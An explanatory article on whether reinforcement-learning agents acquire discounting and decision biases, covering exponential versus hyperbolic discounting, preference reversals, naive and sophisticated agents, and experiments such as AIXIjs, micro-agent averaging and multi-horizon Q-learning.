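# Whether Reinforcement-Learning Agents Acquire Discounting and Other Decision Biases

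## Discounting, decision biases and how to tell whether a trained agent has them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Developers use RL to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models.

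A trained agent's choices may follow patterns that nobody intended. For example, the agent may take a small immediate reward over a larger one a few steps later, or avoid a gamble with a higher average reward than the safe option. Psychologists and economists have long studied such habits in people and other animals. Discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the later it comes, is among the best known. Whether trained agents acquire similar habits, and from where, is an open question that fairly few experiments have tested directly.

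### Policy, reward and the discount factor

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines a policy broadly, as a function from everything that has happened so far to a probability for each action. A policy that depends only on the current state is stationary. Saying that an agent "prefers" one reward to another means only that its policy chooses the first over the second.

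The return is the total that the agent's training aims to make large. It adds up the rewards of a whole run, or episode, after multiplying each by a weight that depends on its delay:

return = d(0)·r₀ + d(1)·r₁ + d(2)·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The weights d(t) form the discount function. Skalse and Abate allow any function that equals 1 at zero delay and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. Standard RL uses d(t) = γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 one step away, 8.1 two steps away and about 3.5 ten steps away.

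These weights sum to 1/(1−γ), which gives a rough effective horizon of 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The weights decline gradually, so rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its weight, but one 500 steps away keeps less than 1 per cent, so the agent has almost no reason to work for it. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, point out that choosing γ imposes a time-scale on the environment, and that this time-scale may be wrong.

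*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) mentions three reasons to discount future rewards: to express a time preference, to represent the chance that the episode ends at an unknown moment, and to make learning more stable by reducing the variance and approximation error that distant rewards introduce. Fedus and colleagues note that researchers have also come to treat the discount factor, γ, as a hyperparameter that they tune for good performance. An engineer can therefore make an agent impatient just to stabilize its training, without wanting it to prefer earlier rewards.

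Discounting a reward by γ^t is equivalent to weighting it by the probability that the episode lasts long enough for the agent to collect it, if the episode has a known, constant hazard rate λ (the chance per unit of time that it ends). The probability of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), which equals γ^t when γ = e^(−λ). The discount factor γ can then be read as the probability that the episode continues for one more step, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step.

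Exponential weights are also practical because the return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, with the same γ at every step. An agent can therefore improve its estimate of a state's value (the expected return from that state under its policy) using its estimate for the next state. Many RL algorithms use this recursion, and several of them learn Q-values, the expected returns from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards.

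### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

People, monkeys, rats and pigeons do not seem to discount exponentially. Fedus and colleagues cite a large body of experiments in which a hyperbola, d(t) = 1/(1+kt), describes choices better, where t is the delay and k is a positive number that sets the steepness. They add that researchers have disputed how accurate the model is. Under exponential discounting, each further step of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining weight, which is 20 per cent when γ = 0.8. Under hyperbolic discounting, that fraction shrinks as the delay grows. When k = 1, the first step removes half the weight, and the step from a delay of ten to a delay of eleven removes only a twelfth of what remains.

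That difference can reverse a preference. With k = 1, an agent choosing between 10 units after 1 step and 15 units after 3 steps values the smaller reward at 10/(1+1) = 5 and the larger at 15/(1+3) = 3.75, so it takes the smaller. Adding the same number of steps to both delays can make it prefer the larger.

| Steps added to both delays | Hyperbolic, k = 1: 10 units against 15 | Exponential, γ = 0.8: 10 units against 15 |
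|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 against 3.75 | 8 against 7.68 |
| 2 | 2.5 against 2.5 | 5.12 against 4.92 |
| 10 | 0.83 against 1.07 | 0.86 against 0.82 |

With two steps added to both delays, the hyperbolic agent is indifferent between the rewards. With more than two, it prefers the larger, later reward, but it switches to the smaller, sooner one when fewer than two steps of the added delay remain. This switch is called a preference reversal. The exponential agent never reverses, because adding ten steps multiplies both of its values by 0.8^10 and leaves their ratio unchanged.

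Fedus and colleagues illustrate human discounting with a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today. Offered $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. Hyperbolic discounting with any k above 0.1 per day reproduces both choices. Exponential discounting with a single γ cannot, because someone who takes the million today must have a daily γ below about 0.91 and would therefore also take the earlier million a year from now. They caution that the reversal might not appear for $1 against $1.10, because people's discount rates vary with the size of the reward.

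An agent is time-consistent if it still wants to carry out its earlier plan when the time comes. Among agents that measure delay from the present moment, only exponential discounters are guaranteed to be time-consistent, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. Consistency requires the exchange rate between a reward at delay t and a reward at delay t+1 to be the same for every t. Otherwise, the agent's preference between some pair of rewards would reverse as they drew nearer. Each delay's discount weight must therefore be a fixed multiple, γ, of the one before, so if the first weight is 1, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on, which is exponential discounting.

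Skalse and Abate show what goes wrong otherwise with a small example about a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and enjoying the benefits one step later brings 30; going home brings 0 and ends the episode. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before it buys, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home. Once it has bought the membership, exercise is no longer a step away, and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. The agent goes home, having paid for nothing. (An agent that foresaw its own change of mind would save the fee.)

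The example also shows that an agent with hyperbolic discounting may have no optimal policy in the usual sense. Under exponential discounting, the optimal policy has the highest value from every state. No policy does in the gym example, because exercising is best by the weights the agent applies before it buys, but going home is best by the weights it applies afterwards. Skalse and Abate conclude that researchers must decide what they mean by an agent that "uses" hyperbolic discounting before they can model one. Hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity, so an endless task may have no finite return. Most of Skalse and Abate's results therefore assume episodes that must end.

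### Biased relative to which objective

A decision bias is a systematic departure of an agent's choices from what is optimal under a stated objective, so the same choice can be biased under one objective and optimal under another. For example, a corridor might fork, with 10 units of reward one step down the left branch and 15 units three steps down the right. An agent trained with γ = 0.8 learns to go left, which is optimal under its training objective. If the experimenter scores the agent by undiscounted total reward, the same policy forgoes a third of the available reward and looks impatient.

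A small change in the task reverses the conclusion again. Suppose the agent returns to the fork as soon as it collects a reward, and has a thousand steps in total. Going left now earns 10 units per step, and going right earns 5. An agent that doesn't discount at all should go left every time, because taking the sooner reward leaves it more time to collect others. It would be a mistake to infer from these choices that the agent values rewards more when they come early.

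Biases can also be built in or acquired. A built-in bias is one that someone wrote into the objective or the algorithm, such as a low γ, a hyperbolic discount function or a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. An acquired bias is one that learning produces without anyone having specified it. If training maximised the undiscounted total and the agent still took the 10 units at the one-visit fork, its impatience would be acquired. Varying γ is a rough way to tell the two apart. Impatience that grows as γ is lowered and fades as γ approaches 1 is probably built in. If it persists when γ is close to 1 but shifts with the training tasks, it is probably acquired.

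Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose every training episode has a 20 per cent chance of ending at each step, and the objective contains no discount. The agent should then value a reward at delay t at 0.8^t of its size, and should go left at the fork. This impatience is learned, because the objective doesn't specify it, but it isn't a bias under training conditions, where the episode may end before a delayed reward arrives. It becomes a bias if it persists when the agent is moved to an environment without that risk. Even hyperbolic discounting can be correct when the chance of the episode ending is unknown.

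Interest in acquired biases comes partly from shard theory, a hypothesis about human values that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. It describes a value as an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives the example of a person whose reward system responds to a friend's smile. The thoughts that led there, such as deciding to see the friend, grow stronger and influence later choices. Proponents extend the theory to biases. They argue that the genome cannot specify where in the brain a learned concept will end up, so it is unlikely to hardwire biases that act on such concepts, and people must learn those biases during their lives. If so, artificial learners might acquire biases too, and *Shard theory is it true for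 humans* mentions this extension from people to RL-trained AI. The same essay, which compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, finds that it captures conditioning but leaves out top-down influences, such as a deliberate plan that overrides a habit. Critics add that human biases are partly heritable, and proponents reply that genes could shape a bias indirectly by tuning how the brain learns. The opposite view is that training removes any bias that lowers reward, because it strengthens behaviour that earns more. Both views may be partly right. Training can remove a bias only if the bias lowers reward on the training tasks and the agent tries the better alternative often enough to learn from it.

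### Three kinds of measurement

The classic method, taken from studies of animals and people, is to measure indifference points. An indifference point is the immediate reward that an agent values as much as a given delayed one. To find it, the experimenter fixes the delayed reward, say 10 units after 3 steps, and varies the immediate reward until the agent's choice switches. An exponential agent with γ = 0.8 switches at 5.12 units, and a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 switches at 2.5. The experimenter repeats this at several delays to trace out the discount function and sees which formula fits the points best.

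How easily a test can distinguish hyperbolic from exponential discounting depends heavily on the range of delays. A hyperbola with k = 0.1 and an exponential with γ = 0.92 differ by less than 0.02 at every whole-number delay up to five steps, so a little noise in the choices would hide the difference. At twenty steps, the hyperbola gives a weight of 0.33 and the exponential gives 0.19, a difference that is easy to detect.

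Even a good hyperbolic fit over a wide range does not establish that an agent reverses its preferences. Averaging over agents that never reverse can produce a similar curve. Take two exponential agents, one with γ = 0.5 and one with γ = 0.9. Their average indifference points for a reward of 10 are 7 at one step, 5.3 at two and about 4.3 at three, so each further step reduces the value by a smaller proportion than the one before, as in a hyperbola, though neither agent ever reverses. A single agent could also apply hyperbolic weights from the start of the episode and keep to them. Its indifference points at the start would lie on a perfect hyperbola, but it would still carry out its plans. Such an agent needs a policy that takes elapsed time into account, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* faults Fedus and colleagues for overlooking this need when they built their hyperbolic agent.

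A reversal test checks whether an agent's preference between two rewards flips depending on how far off they are, without assuming a discounting formula. The simple version offers the same pair twice, once with both rewards near and once with both far off. The stricter version lets the agent choose early, then offers the choice again when the rewards are near. Only the stricter version shows that the agent abandons its own plans, because an agent that counts delays from the start of the episode would flip in the simple version but not in the stricter one. A flip does not reveal the shape of the discount function, since many non-exponential shapes allow it, and an agent that chooses almost at random between near-equal options will flip by accident. The lack of a flip proves little if the experimenter picked the wrong pair. For example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 prefers 40 units after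 3 steps to 10 units after 1 step, no matter how much delay is added to both.

The remaining method is to compare the agent with a known optimal policy. In a small enough environment, a researcher can calculate the best choice in every state under a stated objective, then record where the agent departs from it and how much reward the agent loses as a result. This also works for biases unrelated to delay, such as risk aversion, which is the choice of a safe reward over a variable one of equal or higher average value. The comparison measures the size of a departure but does not identify its cause.

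Skalse and Abate stress that several different preferences can produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent that takes 10 units of reward after 1 step over 15 after 3 could be an exponential discounter with any γ below about 0.82, a hyperbolic discounter with any k above one third, or a planner that gives full weight to the next two steps and none to anything later. Adding ten steps to both delays distinguishes the three. The exponential agent still takes the 10 units, the hyperbolic agent switches to the 15, and the short-sighted planner is indifferent because it gives both rewards zero weight.

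## A planning agent with hyperbolic discounting that puts off its task

If training gave an agent a hyperbolic discount function, the agent should behave much like one whose designer wrote the function in. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, studied an agent with a built-in discount function on AIXIjs, a web platform for simulating agents in small artificial environments. Their agent, AIμ, does no learning and plans with exact knowledge of how its environment works, so its choices reflect only the discount function and any planning errors.

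### The AIXIjs experiment

At every step the agent has two actions. One gives an immediate reward of 4 and sends the agent back to the start. The other moves it one place along a chain and gives no reward, except that the sixth such move in a row gives 1,000. Over 200 steps, always following the chain yields a total reward of 33,000, while always taking the immediate reward yields 792.

The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search. Before each action, it simulates thousands of possible futures, up to ten steps long, concentrating on the actions that have done best so far. It takes the action with the highest estimated value, then searches again at the next step. The search tree contains a plan, the sequence of actions that currently looks best, so the experimenters could check whether the agent kept to its plans. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the one planned at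 the previous step. They ignored older plans because the deeper parts of a search tree are unreliable.

The experiment compared three discount functions. In the table, s is the present time and t is the time of the reward. "Geometric" is another name for exponential, and κ is the steepness, written as k in the hyperbolic formula above.

| Discount function | Weight | Settings tested | Behaviour | Inconsistent actions |
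|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^t | γ from 0.1 to 1.0 | Takes the 4 up to γ = 0.4, erratic at 0.5, follows the chain from 0.6 | None |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+κ(t−s)) | κ from 1.0 to 3.0 | Follows the chain below κ = 1.8, takes the 4 from 1.8 upwards | All 200 at κ = 1.8, none elsewhere |
| Power | t^(−1.01) | One | Takes the 4 for about 100 steps, then alternates, then follows the chain | None |

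The hyperbolic row follows the conference abstract by Lamont and colleagues. Their longer paper reverses the inequalities, which must be a slip, because a larger κ means steeper discounting.

Only one of the eleven values of κ produced any inconsistency, and with that value it appeared at every step. The agent planned to take the 4 units once more and then follow the chain to the 1,000, but one step later it made the same plan again, and after 200 steps it still had not started along the chain.

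This agent took the same actions and earned the same total, 792, as the agents with κ of 2 or more, which planned to take the 4 units every time. The experimenters could tell them apart only because tree search produces a plan they could read, whereas a neural-network policy usually outputs just the next action.

The value κ = 1.8 deserves little weight, because an exact planner using the published formula would have left immediately. Setting off at once is worth 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100, while taking the 4 first is worth 4 + 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 6), or about 89. The search may have undervalued the chain, since many simulated futures turn back before the sixth move. Lamont and colleagues also warn that later versions of the software may need different search settings to reproduce the result. But the geometric agents used the same search settings and never broke a plan, so the discount function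 did make a difference.

### A task that always looks better later

A smaller example shows the mechanism without any planning error. Doing a task gives the agent a reward of −5 immediately and +12 two steps later. The agent can do the task once, at any step, or never. The table shows the agent's current valuation of each plan.

| Do the task | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Exponential, γ = 0.6 |
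|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −1.00 | 2.68 | −0.68 |
| In 1 step | 0.50 | 2.14 | −0.41 |
| In 2 steps | 0.73 | 1.72 | −0.24 |
| In 3 steps | 0.75 | 1.37 | −0.15 |
| In 4 steps | 0.71 | 1.10 | −0.09 |

For the hyperbolic agent, doing the task now is worth −5 + 12/3 = −1. Doing it one step from now is worth −5/2 + 12/4 = 0.5, because one step of delay halves the weight of the cost but reduces the weight of the reward by only a quarter. The best date is three steps away. When the agent reaches that date, the best date is again three steps away, so it postpones the task forever and forgoes a net gain of 7 units.

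An exponential discounter does the task immediately or never, because each step of waiting multiplies the value of the whole plan by γ. Waiting shrinks a positive value, so the agent acts at once, but it cannot make a negative value positive, so in that case the agent never acts. For this task, the value changes sign at a γ of about 0.65.

### Which discount functions keep an agent to its plans

The result that only exponential discounting is consistent assumes that the weights depend on delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop that assumption and let the weights change with the agent's age. Write d(s,t) for the weight that an agent of age s gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each age s, there is a number α(s) such that

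d(s,t) = α(s) · d(1,t) for every t from s onwards.

To avoid preference reversals, the agent's discount weights at any later age must be a rescaled copy of what remains of the original weights. Rescaling, which also occurs under exponential discounting, doesn't change the order of the plans. Any other change in the weights allows a reversal for some pair of rewards.

The theorem allows some discount functions that are far from exponential. An agent is consistent if it weights all rewards equally up to a fixed date and ignores any after it. The power discounter in AIXIjs is also consistent, because its weights depend on the date of the reward and not on the agent's age. It still becomes more patient as it ages. At age 1, it gives a reward six steps away about 14 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and at age 100 it gives about 94 per cent. An exact planner with these weights would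 have foreseen from the start its switch from the 4 units to the chain, though an experimenter who saw the switch might mistake it for a preference reversal.

Conversely, an agent can procrastinate without discounting hyperbolically. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives full weight to rewards at the present step and the next, and none to later ones. It can collect a reward only once, worth 1/2 at step one, 2/3 at step two, 3/4 at step three and so on. Waiting one more step always offers a slightly larger reward, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have this kind of discount function. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in such programs because few strategy games have rewards arranged like this.

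They also bound the damage from small inconsistencies. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value an agent loses by later changing its plan, measured by its original weights, is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive ages. Rounding errors in an exponential discount therefore do little harm, as does cutting off a planner's search if the cut-off is far enough in the future.

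### Naive and sophisticated agents

An inconsistent agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees its own changes of mind. A naive agent makes the plan that is best under its current discount weights and assumes it will follow that plan. The AIXIjs agent is naive because it replans at each step without considering that it will replan again. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses its current action accordingly. Skalse and Abate add the resolute agent, which keeps its initial weights for the whole episode. In their gym example, the resolute agent buys a membership and exercises, the naive agent buys one and goes home, and the sophisticated agent never buys one. They prove that all three definitions give the same policies under exponential discounting.

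*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example in which foresight changes when a person does a task. Someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values to the person of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The person gives half weight to everything after the present day, a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting called quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

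On the first Saturday, the naive person compares a cost of 3 now with half of 5 next week, and waits. She waits again on the second Saturday, when she compares 5 with half of 8, and on the third, when she compares 8 with half of 13. She ends up writing the report on the fourth, at a cost of 13. The sophisticated person reasons backwards. She knows she would put the report off on the third Saturday, so waiting on the second would mean writing it on the fourth, at a cost of 13 that counts as 6.5. That is worse than 5, so she would write it on the second Saturday. Knowing this, she skips the first, since half of 5 is less than 3. Someone without the bias would write it on the first Saturday, at a cost of 3.

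Foresight can also make the outcome worse. If the same numbers are rewards and the person has one ticket, the unbiased choice is to wait for the film worth 13. The naive person gives in on the third Saturday and gets 8. The sophisticated person expects to give in on the third Saturday, concludes that she would therefore also give in on the second, and uses the ticket on the first, for 3.

This backward reasoning treats the agent's decisions as a game between a series of selves, with one self choosing at each step. All of them care about the same stream of rewards, but each weighs it from its own moment. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game if no self could do better by its own weights by changing only its own action. Such a policy is consistent because no self has a reason to depart from it when its turn comes, but it may not be good by any self's standards. In the task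 with rewards of −5 and 12, every self compares −1 for acting with at least 0 for waiting, so a sophisticated agent never does the task either. But it knows that it won't, and it would give up as much as 0.75 units of reward now for a device that forced it to act in three steps' time. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it expects to act anyway.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium exists even in an endless task, if the rewards still to come eventually count for almost nothing. There may be several equilibria, and their two-step agent has exactly two: cashing in at odd steps, which earns 1/2, and cashing in at even steps, which earns 2/3. They regard this ambiguity as another reason to give agents consistent discount functions. In finance, *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024) faces the same difficulty. Without a final step to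 reason back from, it is hard to show that an equilibrium exists, and its value may not be unique.

Standard RL algorithms assume that the rest of an optimal plan will still be optimal when the agent reaches it, which fails for inconsistent preferences. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, propose algorithms that look for an equilibrium instead. These settle the last step's action first and work backwards, choosing each earlier action assuming the later ones will stand. Lesmana and Pun prefer this to committing to one plan at the start, because a random environment may depart from what was expected when the plan was made. Their method covers tasks with a fixed end, and researchers are still working on the general theory, as in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026).

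A trained agent's learning method probably influences which type it resembles. An agent that re-plans at every step from a model of its environment will tend to be naive. An agent that learns the value of an action from the rewards it later receives under its own policy is closer to the sophisticated type, because those values already reflect its later lapses.

### Choosing tasks that expose the inconsistency

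Ten of the eleven hyperbolic agents in AIXIjs never broke a plan, although inconsistency was built into all of them, because the action they planned for each step was still the one they preferred when they reached it. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) reports a related result for agents that choose a path through a network of sub-tasks. An inconsistent agent can expend much more effort than an optimal one only if the network contains a large structure of a particular kind that allows repeated postponement. An agent could therefore complete a long series of ordinary tasks without revealing a hyperbolic discount.

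Recording when an agent finishes a task doesn't help much either. Heidhues and Strack (2021, *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*) consider someone with a deadline whose net benefit from doing the task varies randomly from period to period. They prove that if she hasn't finished yet, her chance of finishing rises towards the deadline whether or not she gives extra weight to the present. If the observer doesn't know how the benefits vary, any such rising pattern is compatible with any degree of present bias, including none. An RL experimenter is better placed because she sets the rewards, though she can't be sure that the trained agent's own values match them.

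O'Donoghue and Rabin show how to build tasks in which a single sequence of choices reveals time inconsistency. For example, an agent might have to do a job at exactly one of three steps, with the effort required immediately and the reward arriving later.

| Step | Cost, at once | Reward, later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

A naive agent that gives half weight to the future does the job at step 3, which a time-consistent agent would never do because step 1 has a higher reward and a lower cost. At step 1 the naive agent values acting at 0.5 and waiting for step 2 at (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5, so it waits. At step 2 it values acting at 8/2 − 5 = −1 and waiting at −0.5, so it waits again. At step 3 it does the job at a cost of 1 and gets no reward. If the experimenter removes the option of acting at step 2, which the agent never used, the agent does the job at step 1. A time-consistent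 agent's choice would not change when an unused option was removed.

A sophisticated agent does the job at step 1 of this task, so it looks consistent. Its inconsistency shows up in a different task, with immediate rewards and delayed penalties, where it acts too early in order to keep its next self from doing something worse. An experimenter who doesn't know which type of agent she has needs both tasks. She should also present them without further training, because an agent that practised the three-step job for many episodes to maximize total reward could learn to act at step 1 whatever it does on other tasks.

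## Agents that learn with many discount factors or under unknown risk

The AIXIjs agent discounted hyperbolically because its designers gave it the formula. An agent can also end up with a hyperbolic discount function by averaging exponential discount functions, either over many discount factors or over the possible hazard rates of an environment whose risk is unknown. The two averages are almost the same mathematically. But an agent that is uncertain about the hazard rate can learn about it during the episode, and if it does, it keeps to its plans.

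### Averaging over discount factors

Averaging γ^(kt) over every γ between 0 and 1 gives the hyperbola exactly:

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

The integral of γ^(kt) over γ is γ^(kt+1)/(kt+1), which equals 1/(1+kt) at γ = 1 and 0 at γ = 0. Averaging γ^(kt) evenly over all discount factors from 0 to 1 therefore gives the hyperbola 1/(1+kt). An average over just five discount factors is close to this. With k = 1 and a delay of t = 3, the discount factors 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give weights of 0.001, 0.027, 0.125, 0.343 and 0.729. Their average is 0.245, and the hyperbola gives 0.25.

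The average falls steeply at first because the impatient components lose most of their weight within a few steps. After ten steps, nearly all the remaining weight is on the component with γ = 0.9, and the average falls by only about 12 per cent with each further step. Because the decline slows, delaying two rewards equally can reverse the agent's preference between them, even though no component's preference changes. The table shows how each component values the two rewards used earlier, 10 units after 1 step and 15 after 3, and the same rewards delayed by ten more steps.

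| Component | 10 after 1 step | 15 after 3 steps | 10 after 11 steps | 15 after 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | 1.0 | under 0.1 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| γ = 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| γ = 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.9 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| γ = 0.7 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| γ = 0.9 | 9.0 | 10.9 | 3.14 | 3.81 |
| Average | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Four of the five components assign a higher value to the 10 units at both distances. When the rewards are near, those four together outweigh the component with γ = 0.9. They assign almost no value to distant rewards, so the γ = 0.9 component then determines the choice. If the agent instead counted how many components favored each reward, ignoring the size of the differences in value, it would take the 10 units at both distances.

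### A simulated animal made of exponential learners

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, used this kind of averaging to explain how an animal could discount hyperbolically. Temporal-difference learning, which is based on the value recursion described earlier, needs the same discount factor at every step, but in hyperbolic discounting the factor changes from step to step. Their simulated animal therefore consists of many "micro-agents", each with its own γ, picked at random between 0 and 1, and its own table of learned values. The animal chooses an action by pooling the micro-agents' values for it.

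They tested the animal with a procedure that the psychologist James Mazur had devised for real ones. It offers two levers, which might give 10 units after a fixed delay A and 20 units after an adjustable delay B. The experimenter looks for the B at which the animal presses both levers equally often, then repeats the search for other values of A. A hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when 10/(1+kA) = 20/(1+kB), which rearranges to

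B = 2A + 1/k

An exponential discounter is indifferent between a smaller reward after delay A and a larger reward after delay B when B equals A plus a constant, about 3.1 steps for γ = 0.8. Plotting B against A at the indifference points therefore gives a slope of 1 for an exponential discounter and a slope equal to the ratio of the larger reward to the smaller for a hyperbolic one. The simulated animal's slopes matched that ratio. With 200 micro-agents, a hyperbola fitted its discount curve almost perfectly.

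This test finds indifference points. The animal can only wait after it presses a lever, so the experiment did not measure whether the animal would abandon a plan.

In further simulations, the result depended on how the agent stored values. Kurth-Nelson and Redish represented the same ten-step wait either as one long state or as a chain of ten short ones. An agent that applies the hyperbolic formula with k = 1 to each change of state gives a reward a weight of 1/11 after the one long state. Along the chain, it halves the value ten times, to less than a thousandth, so it discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5. Micro-agents that shared one table of values also discounted exponentially along the chain, because they averaged their discount factors at every link and passed on a single number. Only micro-agents with separate tables stayed hyperbolic in both versions. An ordinary agent with a single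 value function would therefore not become hyperbolic just because its γ varied from one update to the next.

The animal also discounted more slowly when the mix of discount factors had more high values of γ, and faster when it had more low ones. A population split between very patient and very impatient micro-agents need not produce a hyperbola. Because the designer chooses the mix, this hyperbolic discounting is still a built-in bias, even though nobody programmed the formula directly.

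Kurth-Nelson and Redish cite some evidence for several time scales in the brain. Imaging studies suggest a range of discount factors across the striatum, which receives signals from dopamine neurons. The learning error in their simulation, averaged over the micro-agents, also resembles recorded dopamine activity. Neither finding establishes that individual dopamine neurons have different discount factors.

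### Hyperbolic discounting from an unknown hazard rate

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, arrived at the hyperbola from a different direction. Suppose each episode has a constant hazard rate λ that the agent cannot observe. Before the episode starts, the agent's belief about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes low rates the most likely and high rates increasingly rare:

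p(λ) = (1/k) · e^(−λ/k)

If the agent knew λ, its chance of surviving t steps would be e^(−λt). Since it doesn't, it has to average that chance over its belief:

expected survival = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) · e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ

= (1/k) · ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

= (1/k) / (1/k + t)

= 1/(1 + kt)

Weighting rewards by this chance maximises the agent's expected undiscounted total reward, so hyperbolic discounting is optimal when judged from the start of the episode.

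This is the same average as the micro-agents', with each possible λ corresponding to an exponential discounter whose γ is e^(−λ). When k = 1, every γ between 0 and 1 is equally likely under the belief about λ, as in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's main simulations. Other beliefs about λ give different discount curves. An agent certain that λ = k should discount exponentially, and one that thinks every rate from 0 to k is equally likely should use the weight (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

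### A deep-learning agent with several horizons

Fedus and colleagues combined the two ideas in a deep RL agent. One neural network converts the game screen into an internal representation, and a set of small output layers computes Q-values from it, one layer for each γ. Each layer learns by ordinary Q-learning with its own discount factor. To act, the agent adds up the layers' Q-values and picks the action with the highest sum, weighting each γ in proportion to

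w(γ) = (1/k) · γ^(1/k − 1)

These weights are equal when k = 1. When k = 0.05, about 88 per cent of the weight goes to discount factors above 0.9. The agent approximates the integral with a limited number of layers, and it caps γ because learning becomes unstable when γ is close to 1.

Fedus and colleagues tested the approximation in a toy environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses once which path to follow. Path i is i² steps long, with a reward of i at the end. They trained the agent with hyperbolic weights and no risk of dying, then compared its value estimates with the expected undiscounted reward in episodes with random hazard rates, drawn from Sozou's distribution with a mean of 0.05.

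With k = 0.05, the agent's mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single γ. An agent with γ = 0.975 still chose the best path, but it misjudged the values of the others. For example, 10 units after 100 steps are worth 10/(1 + 0.05 × 100) = 1.67 under hyperbolic discounting, but this agent values them at about 0.80. Given only those 10 units and 1 unit after 1 step to choose from, it would wrongly take the 1 unit.

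The hyperbolic agent's advantage was less clear when its belief about the risk was wrong. Its errors were 0.49, 0.81 and 1.28 with k set to 0.1, 0.025 and 0.2, and the best single γ had a lower error than it did in the last two cases. When the experimenters drew the hazard rates from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

On Atari video games, hyperbolic discounting itself seems to have made little difference. Fedus and colleagues added their method to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, and improved its results on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games. The new agent both learned over several horizons and acted on hyperbolic values. To separate these effects, they trained a control agent that learned the same set of Q-values but acted on a single discount factor. It did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant.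 Much of the gain must therefore have come from learning several horizons as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction problem that improves the network's internal representation. Fedus and colleagues did not find this very surprising, because they expect hyperbolic discounting to help only when the hazard rate is uncertain, and it varies little in these games.

### What an agent learns by surviving

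An agent that has survived for a while has evidence that its environment is fairly safe, because dangerous episodes tend to end early. Bayes' rule tells it how to revise its belief. After s steps, it multiplies the original probability of each λ by the chance of having survived that long, e^(−λs). The result is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + s)), which is another exponential distribution, with a smaller mean:

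k′ = k/(1 + ks)

The agent still discounts hyperbolically, but less steeply the longer it survives. For example, an agent with k = 1 might start an episode 11 steps from a reward of 10 units and 13 steps from a reward of 15. It values them at 0.83 and 1.07, so it plans to take the 15. Ten steps later, k′ is 1/11 and the rewards are 1 and 3 steps away. The agent now values them at 10/(1 + 1/11) = 9.2 and 15/(1 + 3/11) = 11.8, so it takes the 15 as planned. If it had kept k = 1, it would have switched to the 10.

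The probability of surviving the ten steps was 1/11, so surviving them multiplied both values by eleven and left their ratio unchanged. The same holds for any rewards and any s, because the new weights are always the remaining old weights multiplied by a common factor. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for time consistency.

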